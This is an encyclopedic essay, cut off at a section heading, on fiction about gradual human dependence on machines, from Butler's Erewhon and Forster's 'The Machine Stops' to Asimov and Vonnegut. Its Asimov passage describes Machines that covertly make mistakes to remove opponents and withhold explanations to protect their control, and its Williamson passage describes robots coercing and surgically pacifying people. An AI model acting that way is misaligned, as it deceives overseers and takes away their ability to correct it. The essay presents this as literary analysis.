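# Fiction about gradual dependence on machines, from The Machine Stops to Manna and WALL-E

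## What these stories describe, and the idea before Forster

Fiction about gradual dependence on machines is a strand of science fiction in which people hand their work, skills and decisions to automated systems little by little, until they can no longer take them back. They do this for comfort, profit or safety, and each step looks sensible at the time. In takeover stories, by contrast, machines seize control deliberately. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", is a takeover story in which factory-made workers come to despise their human masters and rise up against them.

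John W. Campbell's short story "The Machine" (1935) is one of the clearest examples of gradual dependence on a machine. As Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of the idea of evolving machines, a people on a distant planet build a machine that looks after all their basic needs. They lose their intelligence and their ability to fend for themselves, and come to treat the machine as a god. The machine seizes nothing, and it leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it.

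The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Automation* begins with the utopian dream that machines would free people from labour, as in Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), and describes later utopian writing as largely a loss of faith in that dream. One of the fears that replaced it was that people who relied totally on automated production would be helpless if the machines broke down.

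Four works make up most of this history. E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) puts humanity in underground rooms where one worldwide Machine supplies every need, until it breaks down. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), automatic factories have left most Americans without useful work, and a revolt against automation fails. In Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003), software starts by directing fast-food workers task by task, then spreads through the economy. Pixar's animated film *WALL-E* (2008), directed by Andrew Stanton, follows a rubbish-collecting robot to a spaceship whose human passengers have let machines do everything for them for centuries.

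Machine dependence means that people cannot meet their needs or run their institutions without an automated system. Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task. One can occur without the other. A driver who has forgotten how to read a map has lost a skill but can still get home on foot. A city depends on its power grid even though no resident ever knew how to do the grid's work by hand. Algorithmic management, which matters most for *Manna*, is the use of software to assign, time, rate and discipline people's work.

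Other terms come from writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend and in their interest. Enfeeblement means people becoming weaker or less capable because AI does things for them. Gradual disempowerment is the argument that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. In fiction, a turning point is a single event that settles the outcome of a story, and a point-of-view character is the person through whose perceptions the story is told. A slow loss is awkward for fiction because it may have no turning point, and a point-of-view character living through it may not notice it.

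### Samuel Butler's argument

The idea is older than any of the four works. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Englishman, had a remote sheep run in New Zealand. He had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines. On 13 June the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. In it, Butler looked at machinery as Darwin had looked at animals and asked where it was heading.

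Butler begins by tracing the descent of machines from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He says they have developed far faster than anything in the animal or vegetable kingdom. People drive this development by choosing machines that are useful to them, which has the same effect as natural selection among living things. His example is the watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century that may one day drive clocks to extinction. A footnote adds the tobacco pipe, where the little knob under the bowl was once a broad, flat foot that kept the hot pipe off the table and has shrunk with disuse like a vestigial organ.

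Butler also argues that people are giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expects this power to become for machines what intellect has been for humanity. He concludes that people are making their own successors and will one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people now. He expects machines to treat people kindly, as people treat their livestock, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring. He reckons that if mankind vanished, the machines would fare at least as badly as Britain would if all its animals died and its foreign trade stopped at the same moment. Because more men every day spend their working lives tending machinery, he thinks the machines' supremacy is only a question of time.

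His remedy is to destroy every machine of every sort immediately. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he replies that the objection "at once proves that the mischief is already done". A society is dependent on its machines once it can no longer switch them off. It can reach that point without anybody noticing and without any machine doing anything hostile.

This is a good test of dependence, but Butler says it proves servitude, and for that it is much weaker evidence. People could not give up farming either, yet few would say that farming enslaves them. To show that dependence amounts to subjection, Butler still needs his evolutionary story about machines as our successors, which is the less convincing part of the letter.

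Nine years later, in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave the argument to a philosopher in an imaginary country. A young sheep farmer called Higgs crosses the mountains of an unnamed colony and finds a handsome, hospitable people who are horrified by his pocket watch. The three chapters of "The Book of the Machines" explain their reaction by quoting the old treatise that warned the country against its machinery.

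Atmore, in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'* (2014), reconstructs the treatise as a series of separate arguments, with a comparison to parasites at the center. The human body houses parasites that cannot live outside it, and it cannot live without some of them. The philosopher argues that people and machines now live off each other in the same way, but that the balance is shifting. He claims that without machines people would be extinct in six weeks. The stoker is already almost as much a cook for his engine as a household cook is for a family, and many colliers, coal merchants and sailors also work to feed it.

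The market keeps this going. As Taylor and Dorin point out, the Erewhonian philosopher says people spend "an incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on making machines breed better because they believe it is in their interest. He also fears that if machines make the weak as effective as the strong, selection will no longer favour strength, and the human body may degenerate until it is only rudimentary.

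The novel's largest addition to the letter is an account of the harm that giving up machines would do. Steam power allowed the population to grow, so suddenly removing it would be like doubling the population with no more food to go round, rather than returning the country to its condition before steam. By the same reasoning, the harm would increase with every further year of growth.

The philosopher does address one awkward objection, which he attributes to the many who seem ready to acquiesce. They ask why people should refuse if the machines will look after them better than they now look after themselves. They add, as a comfort, that the change need not hurt, because "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and the desires of people and machines will never clash sharply enough to start a fight. The philosopher has no counterargument about welfare. He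 replies that he has nothing in common with anyone who reasons like that, and that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of his ancestors had been something other than human. He feels the same about his descendants. He is expressing pride, which leaves open the hard question of what contented dependants have lost.

The Erewhonians side with him and choose to suffer at once. The treatise calls for destroying the mechanical improvements of the previous three hundred years. After a long argument about whether to spare a kind of mangle, a laundry machine, they settle on the inventions of the previous 271 years. Atmore estimates that this leaves the country roughly where Europe stood in the late Middle Ages. The plan is milder than the 1863 letter, which spared no machines, but it assumes that there is a safe cut-off date. A second Erewhonian writer doubts the whole approach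 and regards machines as extra limbs. A 2014 essay on the website Critical Posthumanism notes that even the first writer, who opposes machines, concedes much of this, since he holds that machines have made people what they are as much as people have made machines. If he is right, a society without technology might not be a human one, and any cut-off date is arbitrary.

### How far Butler was joking

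Butler denied that he meant the theory seriously. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called it "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He included it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity that reasons from the workings of nature. Samuel Butler had kept quiet about this partly because the novel already contained enough heresy, and partly because the joke was funnier without an explanation. On 30 May he assured Darwin that a new preface would make clear that he had "intended no villainy by the machines". In that preface, published in the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied that he had wanted to laugh at Darwin and hinted at the "specious misuse of analogy" in a book that he would not name.

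Some readers have not believed Butler. The *Butler, Samuel* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats the machine chapters as a harsh parody of Darwin's theory, which it says Butler opposed. But Atmore places Butler's break with Darwin at least ten years after the first machine essays, which counts against this reading, and thinks the novel is less critical of Darwin than people commonly suppose. Atmore calls the book an exercise in irony and leaves open how seriously Butler expected anyone to take it.

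The letters to Darwin are not neutral evidence, since Butler was writing to a famous man whom he admired and feared he had offended. He also worked at the joke for a long time. He says in the 1901 preface to *Erewhon* that he rewrote and enlarged the newspaper letter for a London paper in 1865, and did so again for the novel. But the same preface suggests that he came to hold the rival view in earnest. A second newspaper article, which treated machines "from a different point of view", led him to the biological theory of his *Life and Habit* (1877), which he still thought sound. The article was probably "Lucubratio Ebria" (1865), in which, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* summarises it, machines extend the human body and have improved the species.

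So Butler probably did not believe in a coming race of steam engines, and enjoyed seeing how far he could stretch a bad analogy. The analogy goes wrong in moving from "machines develop as animals do" to "machines are a kind of animal". His point about steam and population does not depend on that step, because a country that uses engines to feed itself cannot simply scrap them, whether or not they are alive.

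### Ease and the Eloi

"Shadows of the Coming Race", a short chapter in George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), has the same theme. Its narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They put the less skilled out of work first and the most intellectual last, while human bodies turn "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* finds it quite possible that she had not, because she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and was a friend of the Darwins.

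While Butler and Eliot focused on the machines, H. G. Wells focused on the people in *The Time Machine* (1895). Its unnamed hero, the Time Traveller, arrives in the year 802,701 and finds the Eloi, a small, pretty, gentle race who live on fruit in huge decaying palaces beside the Thames. They quickly tire of teaching him their language. When one of them, Weena, gets a cramp while bathing and drifts downstream, none of the others tries to save her.

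The Traveller's first explanation is that humanity became too safe. People got rid of disease, want and war one after another, each time for good reason. But hardship had made strength, foresight and loyalty useful. Without it, the weak were as well equipped as the strong, and even better, since a vigorous person would only fret for lack of anything to do. "Strength is the outcome of need", he concludes, and "security sets a premium on feebleness". Wells built a whole world around bodily decline, which Butler's philosopher had raised as one worry among several, and in that world the benefits of safety were real.

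The Traveller then notices a problem with his theory. The Eloi wear good cloth and well-made sandals, but he can find no workshop and no machine. The makers are the Morlocks, who live underground and tend great engines in the dark. He takes them for the descendants of the labouring class. They still clothe the Eloi, perhaps from an old habit of service, and they also eat them. So the Eloi depend on machinery only indirectly, through the people who run it, and the novel is at least as much about class as about technology. The Morlocks have kept more initiative than the Eloi, and the Traveller guesses that this is because they stayed in contact with machinery, "which, however perfect, still needs some little thought outside habit".

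Wells's hero is repeatedly wrong, and he warns that even his final explanation may be mistaken. The decline he describes is also very slow. The Eloi have inherited their weakness after thousands of generations, and no amount of teaching would restore their abilities. Deskilling happens within a working life, and practice can reverse it as long as someone still knows how to do the work. The dependence Butler describes can become inescapable nearly as fast, within the few decades a population needs to outgrow its old means of support. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence and wrote "The Machine Stops" in answer to Wells's more hopeful forecasts, worked on something closer to this shorter scale. The machinery in his story repairs itself, so it needs no Morlocks to maintain it.

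## The Machine Stops (1909): nobody left who can repair the system

*The Machine Stops*, E. M. Forster's only work of science fiction, is a story of about 12,000 words that appeared in the *Oxford and Cambridge Review* in November 1909. It follows a mother and son, Vashti and Kuno, who live on opposite sides of the world and depend on the same Machine for air, food and company. The Machine mends itself so well that people have stopped thinking about repairs.

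### Vashti's cell and Kuno's climb

Vashti lives underground in a small six-sided room, like a cell in a honeycomb, with an armchair and a reading desk. Light and fresh air come from no visible source. She presses buttons to get food, clothes, music, literature, a bed and a hot bath that rises out of the floor. She has no teeth or hair and totters when she has to walk. By her own standards she leads a full life. She knows several thousand people, whom she sees on a glowing blue plate, and she gives a ten-minute lecture on Australian music to an audience who, like her, stay in their armchairs.

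Well before anything breaks, people have made small concessions to the Machine and learned to want what it can supply. Vashti would prefer a smaller bed, but beds are the same size all over the world, and a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine. The blue plate on which people see each other does not transmit nuances of expression, but they long ago accepted the picture as good enough.

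Vashti owns one book, the Book of the Machine, a user's manual published by the Central Committee. When she is hot, has indigestion or cannot think of a word, she looks up which button to press. She also kisses the book three times at night, but first she glances round the room in case anyone is watching, because people in her society consider themselves too advanced for religion.

Kuno calls Vashti and asks her to visit, because he wants to talk "not through the wearisome Machine". She eventually makes the two-day journey by air-ship. The air-ships fly mostly empty, because it is easier to keep the service going than to stop or reduce it. On the way, the blind in her cabin flies up and sunlight comes in. The attendant is as horrified as Vashti, but it is not her place to mend a blind, so she can only suggest another cabin.

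Kuno tells his mother that he has been outside. He began by walking up and down the railway platform near his room until he was tired, and so recovered a sense of near and far as distances he could walk. Then he reasoned that the city's builders had breathed outside air and must have needed ventilation shafts. He found one behind loose tiles in the topmost tunnel, strengthened his arms by holding out his pillow, and climbed a ladder in the dark to a metal stopper about eight feet across. When he jumped for its handle, the stopper blew out of the ground with him clinging to it.

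Kuno landed in a grassy hollow in Wessex, in southern England. The open air hurt him, so he lay beside the hole and sipped the manufactured air pouring from it. By nightfall the Mending Apparatus had closed the leak. Its long white worms then came up the shaft and dragged him down, along with every loose thing in the hollow. A woman who lived on the surface ran to help him, and a worm killed her.

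Visiting the surface is legal for anyone with a permit and a respirator. The Committee objects that Kuno found what he calls "a way of my own", and threatens him with Homelessness, which means exposure on the surface without a respirator. Vashti decides he is mad and goes home.

### From the respirators to the silence

The decline takes years, and its early stages look like improvements. The authorities first abolish respirators, which ends visits to the surface. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer reach their subject, then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when compiled from earlier lectures. One celebrated speaker warns his audience against first-hand ideas. He advises them to study the French Revolution through a chain of ten commentators, each reporting what the last one thought, until they can see it as it would have happened in the days of the Machine.

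Next, people who had kissed the Book in private begin to talk openly about their worship, and soon the Book's first page carries a prayer. Some pray to the lifts, others to the blue plates or the Mending Apparatus. They avoid the word "religion" and still hold, in theory, that the Machine is a human tool, but anyone who refuses the minimum creed risks Homelessness.

Meanwhile, the people who run the Machine know less and less about it. The better each one knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. The designers left full directions before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them, and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole".

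Kuno, whom the Machine has since moved to a room near Vashti's, calls to tell her that it is stopping and that he knows the signs. She laughs. The only fault she has noticed is the gasping sighs that now spoil the symphonies she listens to. She has complained to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix the problem soon. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts no personal complaints and that hers can reach it only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether anyone else has complained, but the question is "unmechanical" and the committee refuses to answer it. Her friend keeps hearing a jarring noise and cannot tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside her head.

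Nobody repairs the faults, and after a time people stop minding them. Vashti comes to hear the sigh in the music as part of the melody. People also get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine.

Then one night the beds fail to appear all over the world. The narrator admits that this may sound ludicrous but dates the collapse of humanity from that night, because people cannot get used to going without sleep. They first suspect that someone is meddling with the Machine to make himself king. The committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. The celebrated lecturer asks everyone to wait patiently for its recovery, out of gratitude for all it has done, and his audience applauds from thousands of miles away.

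The light dims and the air turns foul. Euthanasia, which the Machine used to grant on request so long as deaths did not outnumber births, is rumoured to be out of order too. Some people talk of a provisional dictatorship, and someone asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. This is the story's only attempt to spread general knowledge of the system, and most people pray to their Books.

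The communication system breaks down next, everywhere and without warning. The hum that Vashti has heard since birth also stops, and the silence kills thousands outright. Her door still opens because its simple hinge needs no power from France, but the tunnel outside is full of people fighting, suffocating and shouting for respirators. The light fails, then the air, and she and Kuno find each other among the dying. He tells her that the people on the surface will survive and that humanity has learnt its lesson, but she expects that "some fool will start the Machine again".

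### How the failures feed one another

Divided knowledge is normal in industry and usually does no harm. Few people in a car factory could explain both the engine and the paint, but somebody keeps the plans and knows which specialist to call. In Forster's world the plans survive, but nobody is left to fill that role. The bad music, fruit and water therefore look like separate nuisances, and no one is in a position to ask whether they share a cause. Only Kuno, who has walked the platforms and climbed a shaft, connects them.

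People then get used to the faults and stop complaining. If complaints are the only way to find defects, a fault that everyone has got used to can't be distinguished from one that has been mended. People adapt only to faults that are small or arrive slowly. They never adapt to losing their beds, but by then the Mending Apparatus, which should restore the beds, has broken as well.

The Mending Apparatus is part of the Machine it repairs. Taylor and Dorin read it as an early image of a machine that maintains itself, and blame its disrepair for the catastrophe. It also does damage while it still works, because nobody needs to understand roofs if a hole in one closes by nightfall. Vashti's protest to the committee, "Things are always put right at once," had been true all her life until that week.

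Years of reliable repair make knowledge of the whole Machine seem pointless, and people stop learning it. Without it, they cannot recognise that the sighs in the music mean repair is failing. They get used to the sighs, and the decay spreads unreported until it reaches the beds. Forster never says which part broke first, but since nobody fixes the music, the Mending Apparatus was probably failing long before its committee admitted it. If so, there was a time when the air was still good, the communication lines still worked, and some worker might have learned how the whole Machine fitted together, but people got used to defects such as the mouldy fruit instead.

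The abolition of the respirators causes none of these faults, but it leaves people with no way to survive them. Respirators might have kept people alive on the surface for a while, but perhaps not permanently, because Kuno had to order his from the Machine.

### Why the Central Committee did not cause the changes

The narrator says it would be "a very narrow view of civilization" to credit the Central Committee with abolishing respirators and restoring religion. The Committee announced both changes but did not cause them, any more than kings caused the wars of the imperial age. It gave way to a pressure whose source nobody knew, and then to the next one, and people found it convenient to call this progress.

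The plot mostly supports this. The lecture against first-hand ideas gets tremendous applause because the audience already feels the same way. When people suggest abolishing the air-ships too, nothing happens, because the air-ships have become part of the Machine's system. The Committee can approve little beyond what people already want and the Machine already allows. An essay in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, considers it Forster's great insight that constraint can come from what people think they want, without an evil leader to impose it.

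Seegert (2010), in *Technology and the Fleshly Interface in Forster's "The Machine Stops"*, writes that the Machine bans respirators and brings back worship to combat other rebels like Kuno. This account contradicts the narrator, though the timing fits, because both changes come in the years after Kuno's escape. It would also turn a story about drift into a more familiar one about a regime protecting itself.

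Still, the narrator makes the Committee sound too innocent, because somebody decided how this society controls its members. It examines every infant at birth and destroys those who promise to be strong. The Committee refuses Kuno permission to become a father. The bones of people expelled after a Great Rebellion lie around the exits, left there as a lesson. Gorman Beauchamp, in a 1986 essay that Seegert quotes, calls this arrangement "sovereignty through dependency". Expulsion is a death sentence only because people cannot live outside, so the more they depend on the Machine, the less force anyone needs to govern them. Comfort is enough to keep Vashti obedient, so only the few like Kuno have to be threatened with Homelessness.

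Pressure with no identified source doesn't explain much either. The closest the narrator comes to giving a cause is humanity's desire for comfort, which explains why people accepted each new convenience but not why nobody kept a supply of respirators.

### A reply to Wells, with a debt to Butler

In the preface to his *Collected Short Stories* (1947), Forster called the story "a reaction to one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells". Flaherty (2020), in *'The Machine Stops'*, says this heaven was Wells's *A Modern Utopia* (1905) and argues that Forster answered that book at almost every level. Mukai (2010), in a Japanese article on Forster's story, remarks that Wells's futures were not always heavens, and gives *The Time Machine* as an example.

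Wells proposed that a society could function like a machine, and hoped this would limit pain, fear and anxiety. In Forster's story, all three get worse. Wells's citizens travel regularly and enjoy variety, whereas Forster's stay at home because Pekin is now just like Shrewsbury. Flaherty also finds parodies of Wells's policies on the family, euthanasia and expulsion. In the story, these become a rule that parents' duties end at birth, a queue for permission to die, and Homelessness. On this reading, Forster's main criticism is that Wells was bad at foreseeing unintended consequences. The plot fits that criticism, since the Machine does exactly what its designers wanted for generations and ruins people by doing so.

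Forster was provoked by more than Wells. According to Literary Hub's *How E.M. Forster's Only Foray Into Sci-Fi Predicted Social Distancing*, he was alarmed by the flights of the aviator Henri Farman and took them as proof that machines could do anything and would soon control everything. Seegert adds another provocation, the period's aestheticism, with its wish to experience the world wholly through art. He cites David Leavitt and Mark Mitchell, two editors of Forster's stories, who read this one as a satire on Oscar Wilde's "The Critic as Artist". The lecturer who prefers his ideas tenth-hand fits that reading well.

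Forster acknowledged his debt to Butler. In "A Book That Influenced Me" (1951), his essay on *Erewhon*, he wrote that the only books to influence us are those that "have gone a little farther down our particular path". Butler's influence is easy to see when Kuno bursts out to his mother that people are blood corpuscles in the Machine's arteries, and that it would let them die if it could work without them. Butler's philosopher had described people and machines living off each other in much the same way. But Butler imagined machines that kept improving until they surpassed their makers, whereas Forster's Machine breaks down because the people who understood it have died.

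### Prophecy, nature, desire and AI

Much of the story's modern fame comes from its gadgets. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* reports that readers have hailed it as a prophecy of the internet, globalisation and social distancing. Goody and Whittington describe how Forster suddenly seemed current in the spring of 2020, when people confined to their homes by the pandemic recognised themselves in Vashti. Their days did resemble hers, but this has little to do with why she dies. *Rage against the Machines* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who points out that Plato's cave was never a warning about literal caves and is not particularly worried about a future of people living underground.

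In 2010, Seegert counted fewer than a dozen academic articles devoted to the story in thirty years. Several later readings are about nature. Jonsson, in *Man is the Measure*, finds in the story an implicit call to reject social systems that do not adapt to ecological change. Mitrulescu (2026), in *Against the Machine*, argues that Forster anticipated ecofeminist thinkers such as Val Plumwood and Vandana Shiva, who connect the overuse of technology with the subjugation of nature.

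Pordzik (2010), in *Closet Fantasies and the Future of Desire*, focuses on desire, and the story offers plenty of material. People no longer touch each other, and one air-ship passenger is returning from Sumatra, where the authorities sent him to propagate the race. Kuno complains that the Machine has narrowed love down to a carnal act. Forster was gay in a country where sex between men was a crime, and he had his own reasons to imagine a society that decides who may touch whom. March-Russel, in *When the Machine Stops*, focuses more on imagination. He reads the story, which opens with "Imagine, if you can", as a comment on a shrinking ability to picture any other way of living. This helps explain why people don't act as the Machine declines. Vashti's friend, for example, cannot attach any meaning to the words "the Machine is stopping".

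Writers on AI have taken up the idea of a machine that nobody understands as a whole, and an essay in UnHerd suggests that AI may already be one. The parallel is only partial. In the story, people have lost an understanding that the Machine's designers once had and wrote down. Engineers train a neural network on data and do not specify its inner workings, so there may never have been full directions to lose, which is not obviously better than losing them.

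On the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, Daniel Solove writes that we are well on our way to Forster's dystopia. He quotes the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, who argue that AI systems take over moral choices that people should make, remove the points at which people stop to reflect or disagree, and isolate people from one another, so that institutions can no longer adapt. Forster's Committee of the Mending Apparatus resembles such an institution because it has a procedure for receiving complaints but no way to learn from them.

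Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops*, an essay by the founder of the institute, which promotes human autonomy in the age of AI, draws a more contentious lesson. It compares Vashti's condition to Tocqueville's soft despotism, in which a central power keeps people safe and comfortable while wearing away their independence. According to the essay, two forces push in that direction today: recommender systems, which it estimates mediate about 20% of our waking lives, and top-down AI governance. Forster's text supports the worry about recommender systems much better than the worry about governance. His Central Committee has no plan for the world, and people die because no one is in charge of inspecting the Machine as a whole, so the story could equally be used to argue for stricter oversight. The institute's case does have some support, since Forster's world has one authority, one Book and one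 size of bed, and its failures are worldwide.

### Whether the story is only a dislike of technology

Forster slants the story against the Machine. Before Vashti speaks, he calls her a "swaddled lump of flesh" with a face as white as a fungus. The physicist Sidney Perkowitz, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A great author foresaw our discontent with the 'Internet of Things'* (2015), traces the story's tone to Forster's fear that machines would crush "such a soul as mine". The critic Charles Elkins used the phrase "Liberal-Humanist Hostility to Technology" in the title of his 1983 essay on the story. At the end, the narrator mourns "beautiful naked man", strangled in garments he wove himself, as if there were a natural human being underneath the equipment.

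Seegert criticizes that image, arguing that a body is itself a kind of interface, so no contact is unmediated. Kuno thinks he has met the hills of Wessex directly, but he went to a lecture on Wessex before he set out, and he sees the hills through King Alfred's war with the Danes. The human body was never free of technology either, because people lost their fur and claws partly by making clothes and tools. If a foot is a more authentic connection to the ground than a tyre, must it be bare, or do moccasins count? Seegert does not conclude that all forms of contact are equally good. He suggests asking whom or what a device connects people with, and Vashti's room connects her only with other people and the things they have made.

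He also denies that Forster was simply against technology. *Howards End* describes the great railway stations as gates to the glorious and the unknown. Silvana Caporaletti, another critic he cites, rejects the label "neo-Luddite" and thinks Forster was attacking a refusal to consider what too much mechanisation might do.

The objection does succeed against one part of the story. Forster uses a breakdown in maintenance to settle Kuno and Vashti's quarrel about intimacy, but the breakdown does not prove Kuno right about the blue plate. Even if the plate had carried every nuance of expression, and Vashti had been fit and cheerful, the committees would still have passed her complaint round in a circle. People who met face to face every day could also forget how their power station worked. And if the Mending Apparatus had never failed, Vashti would have lived out a life she liked, and Kuno would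 have had only his own preferences to set against hers.

Vashti learns everything she knows about the Machine's condition through the Machine itself. She and her friend compare their troubles, but each takes hers for private bad luck, the committee will not say how many others have complained, and neither of them can go and look. Vashti has only one source of information and no independent way to check it, which is a narrower complaint than Kuno's. In *Thinking Through the Dream of Automation*, Brincker (2026) reaches a similar view from philosophy. She attributes the harms not to automation or mediation itself but to the loss of the conditions that let us fit mediated experience into a picture of the world, including a sense of time, of place and of other people. Kuno regained a little of his sense of place by walking along the platform.

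Even without the dislike, the story contains an argument that if one system supplies everything, repairs itself and has no rival, its reliability will tend to leave people without the knowledge they would need when it fails. Forster cannot show how likely that is, because he chose to have the Machine break and nobody notice in time. The argument depends most on the assumption that there is only one Machine. If a second Machine served Brazil, people in Sumatra could send there for help when their beds failed to appear.

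## Player Piano (1952) and other postwar stories of automation

Forster's Machine ruins people by breaking down. In the best-known postwar American stories about automation, the machines keep working and mostly do what their designers wanted, so the harm comes from something other than a malfunction.

### Robots that protect people and Machines that manage them

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, edited by John W. Campbell, the author of "The Machine". The story's hero, Underhill, sells household robots in the small town of Two Rivers. The robots are so clumsy that his own clears away a dinner nobody has eaten. One afternoon he finds a new shop selling humanoids, small, graceful black robots whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". One great brain on a distant planet controls them all.

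The humanoids take over the town through marketing. Their booklet shows a woman hammering at a typewriter, then lying on a beach while a humanoid types. Every home gets a free trial. One of Underhill's salesmen rings to resign because his new humanoid has told him that he needn't work any more. The bank, impressed by the newcomers' deposit, refuses Underhill another loan. A humanoid asks him to sign over all his property in exchange for its services, and says that he really has no choice, since human enterprise is no longer necessary. When he drives through a stop light, a humanoid rather than a policeman catches up with him and asks him to be careful until humanoids can take over all the driving.

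Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a rule that protects them from harm without limit ends up forbidding almost everything. The humanoids stop people from cooking, playing sports and working with their hands. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented them to end war. He tries to destroy their central brain and fails, and the humanoids operate on his brain until he is content. Underhill understands what happens to unhappy people, so he assures the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy. He sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

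The humanoids take over partly by consent and partly by force. Most customers sign gladly, and competition ruins the few who won't, long before the humanoids resort to surgery. Williamson also answers the people in *Erewhon* who saw no reason to refuse the care of machines. On the evening he first sees the humanoids, Underhill mends a sagging screen door with a hammer and nails and finds himself whistling. The humanoids could hang a better door, but they could not give him the pleasure of mending it himself. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the ending of Williamson's sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), overturned the moral of the first story. The encyclopedia groups the sequel with other fiction by writers under Campbell's tutelage, who argued that robots would be a great asset if people learned to use them responsibly.

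Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950), makes the best case for letting the machines run things. In 2052, four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct the world's production. There is no unemployment, famine or war. The Machines obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure anyone or to stand by while someone comes to harm. But Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has noticed small mistakes. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is falling behind.

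Nobody can open up a Machine and check it, because mathematicians spent years designing one artificial brain, used it to help design a more complicated one, and repeated the process through ten steps. When Byerley asks a Machine about the steel, it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation". The Society for Humanity is a group of powerful men who resent being subordinate to the Machines. Byerley suspects them of trying to discredit the Machines by disobeying their instructions, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

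Susan Calvin, an elderly expert on robot psychology, tells him that nobody can sabotage the economy by disobeying the Machines, because a Machine treats each act of disobedience as data and allows for it in its next instructions. The Machines must be making the mistakes deliberately, and each mistake has led to an opponent of the Machines losing his position. One man has lost his factory and found another job, and the engineer in charge of the canal no longer runs anything important. She believes the Machines have widened the First Law to cover humanity as a whole. They have concluded that nothing would harm humanity more than losing them, so they are removing the people who might bring that about, as gently as they can.

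Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. "It never had any, really," Calvin answers. She says people were always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war, and economic forces they did not understand. Now the Machines understand those forces and use them for people's good. She adds that nobody knows what humanity's ultimate good is. It might be a farming society with fewer people or one vast city, and people would fight either one because they were not used to it.

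Calvin's case is stronger than it may first seem, because the alternative to the Machines is the history Byerley has just recited to her rather than wise and well-informed self-government. That history is four centuries of wars that each seemed inevitable at the time, the last of them fought with atomic weapons. A man who loses his job in a slump has no more say in it than the canal engineer, who is better looked after.

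But the Machines counteract every attempt to escape their control, which droughts and slumps never did. People learned to store grain and vote out governments, so they had some say and could hope to get more. Calvin's point about the ultimate good also weakens her own conclusion, because if people cannot recognise that good, she cannot know that the Machines are heading towards it. She trusts the First Law, but she admits that her account of how the Machines interpret it is a guess, and the Machines withhold the explanation that would confirm it. Her position is much like that of Vashti, who relies on her Machine for everything she knows about it.

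The story is almost a takeover story, since the Machines act on purpose. But they are defending control over the economy that people had already handed to them because it worked.

### How the engineers record Rudy Hertz

In Asimov's story, the Machines still cannot grade cotton. Experienced buyers do it by pulling a tuft from a bale, teasing it apart, listening to it crackle and touching it with their tongues. They cannot explain how they know the grade, so nobody can turn their judgement into data. In Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), engineers get round this difficulty by not asking the worker to explain anything.

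Player Piano is set ten years after a third world war. While the workers were away fighting, managers and engineers learned to run the factories almost without them, so the workers had no jobs when they came home. They rioted, and the government jailed thousands under laws against sabotage. In the town of Ilium, New York, the managers, engineers and civil servants live in the north-west and the machines are in the north-east. Almost everyone else lives across the river, in Homestead. Few people's daily routines would change if the bridge between the two sides were blown up.

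Paul Proteus, 35, manages the Ilium Works. In Building 58 he inspects fifty old lathes that make motor shafts, controlled by a small loop of magnetic tape. He helped make the master recording about thirteen years earlier, when he and two other young engineers, Ed Finnerty and Lawson Shepherd, asked a foreman for his best machinist. The foreman chose Rudy Hertz, a polite old man close to retirement. The engineers connected recording equipment to the controls of Rudy's lathe and recorded how he switched on the power, set the speed and moved the cutting tool as he made a shaft. The same signals make a lathe repeat those movements, so Paul can now use Rudy's skill to make one shaft or a thousand.

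Nobody exactly deceives Rudy. He doesn't quite understand the equipment, but he is proud that the engineers have chosen him out of thousands of machinists. Afterwards they take him across the street for a beer, which is all he gets from it in the scene. The tape leaves out everything about him that has no bearing on shafts, such as his collie and his belief that a nightly Bible verse could save the world. Because the tape keeps his skill in production, nobody else has a reason to learn it.

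Paul later meets Rudy in a Homestead saloon, where the old man starts up the player piano. Rudy says you can almost see a ghost sitting there "playing his heart out" as the keys move. The novel takes its title from the instrument, which plays from a perforated roll much as the lathes run from their tape.

### EPICAC XIV, the tests and the Reeks and Wrecks

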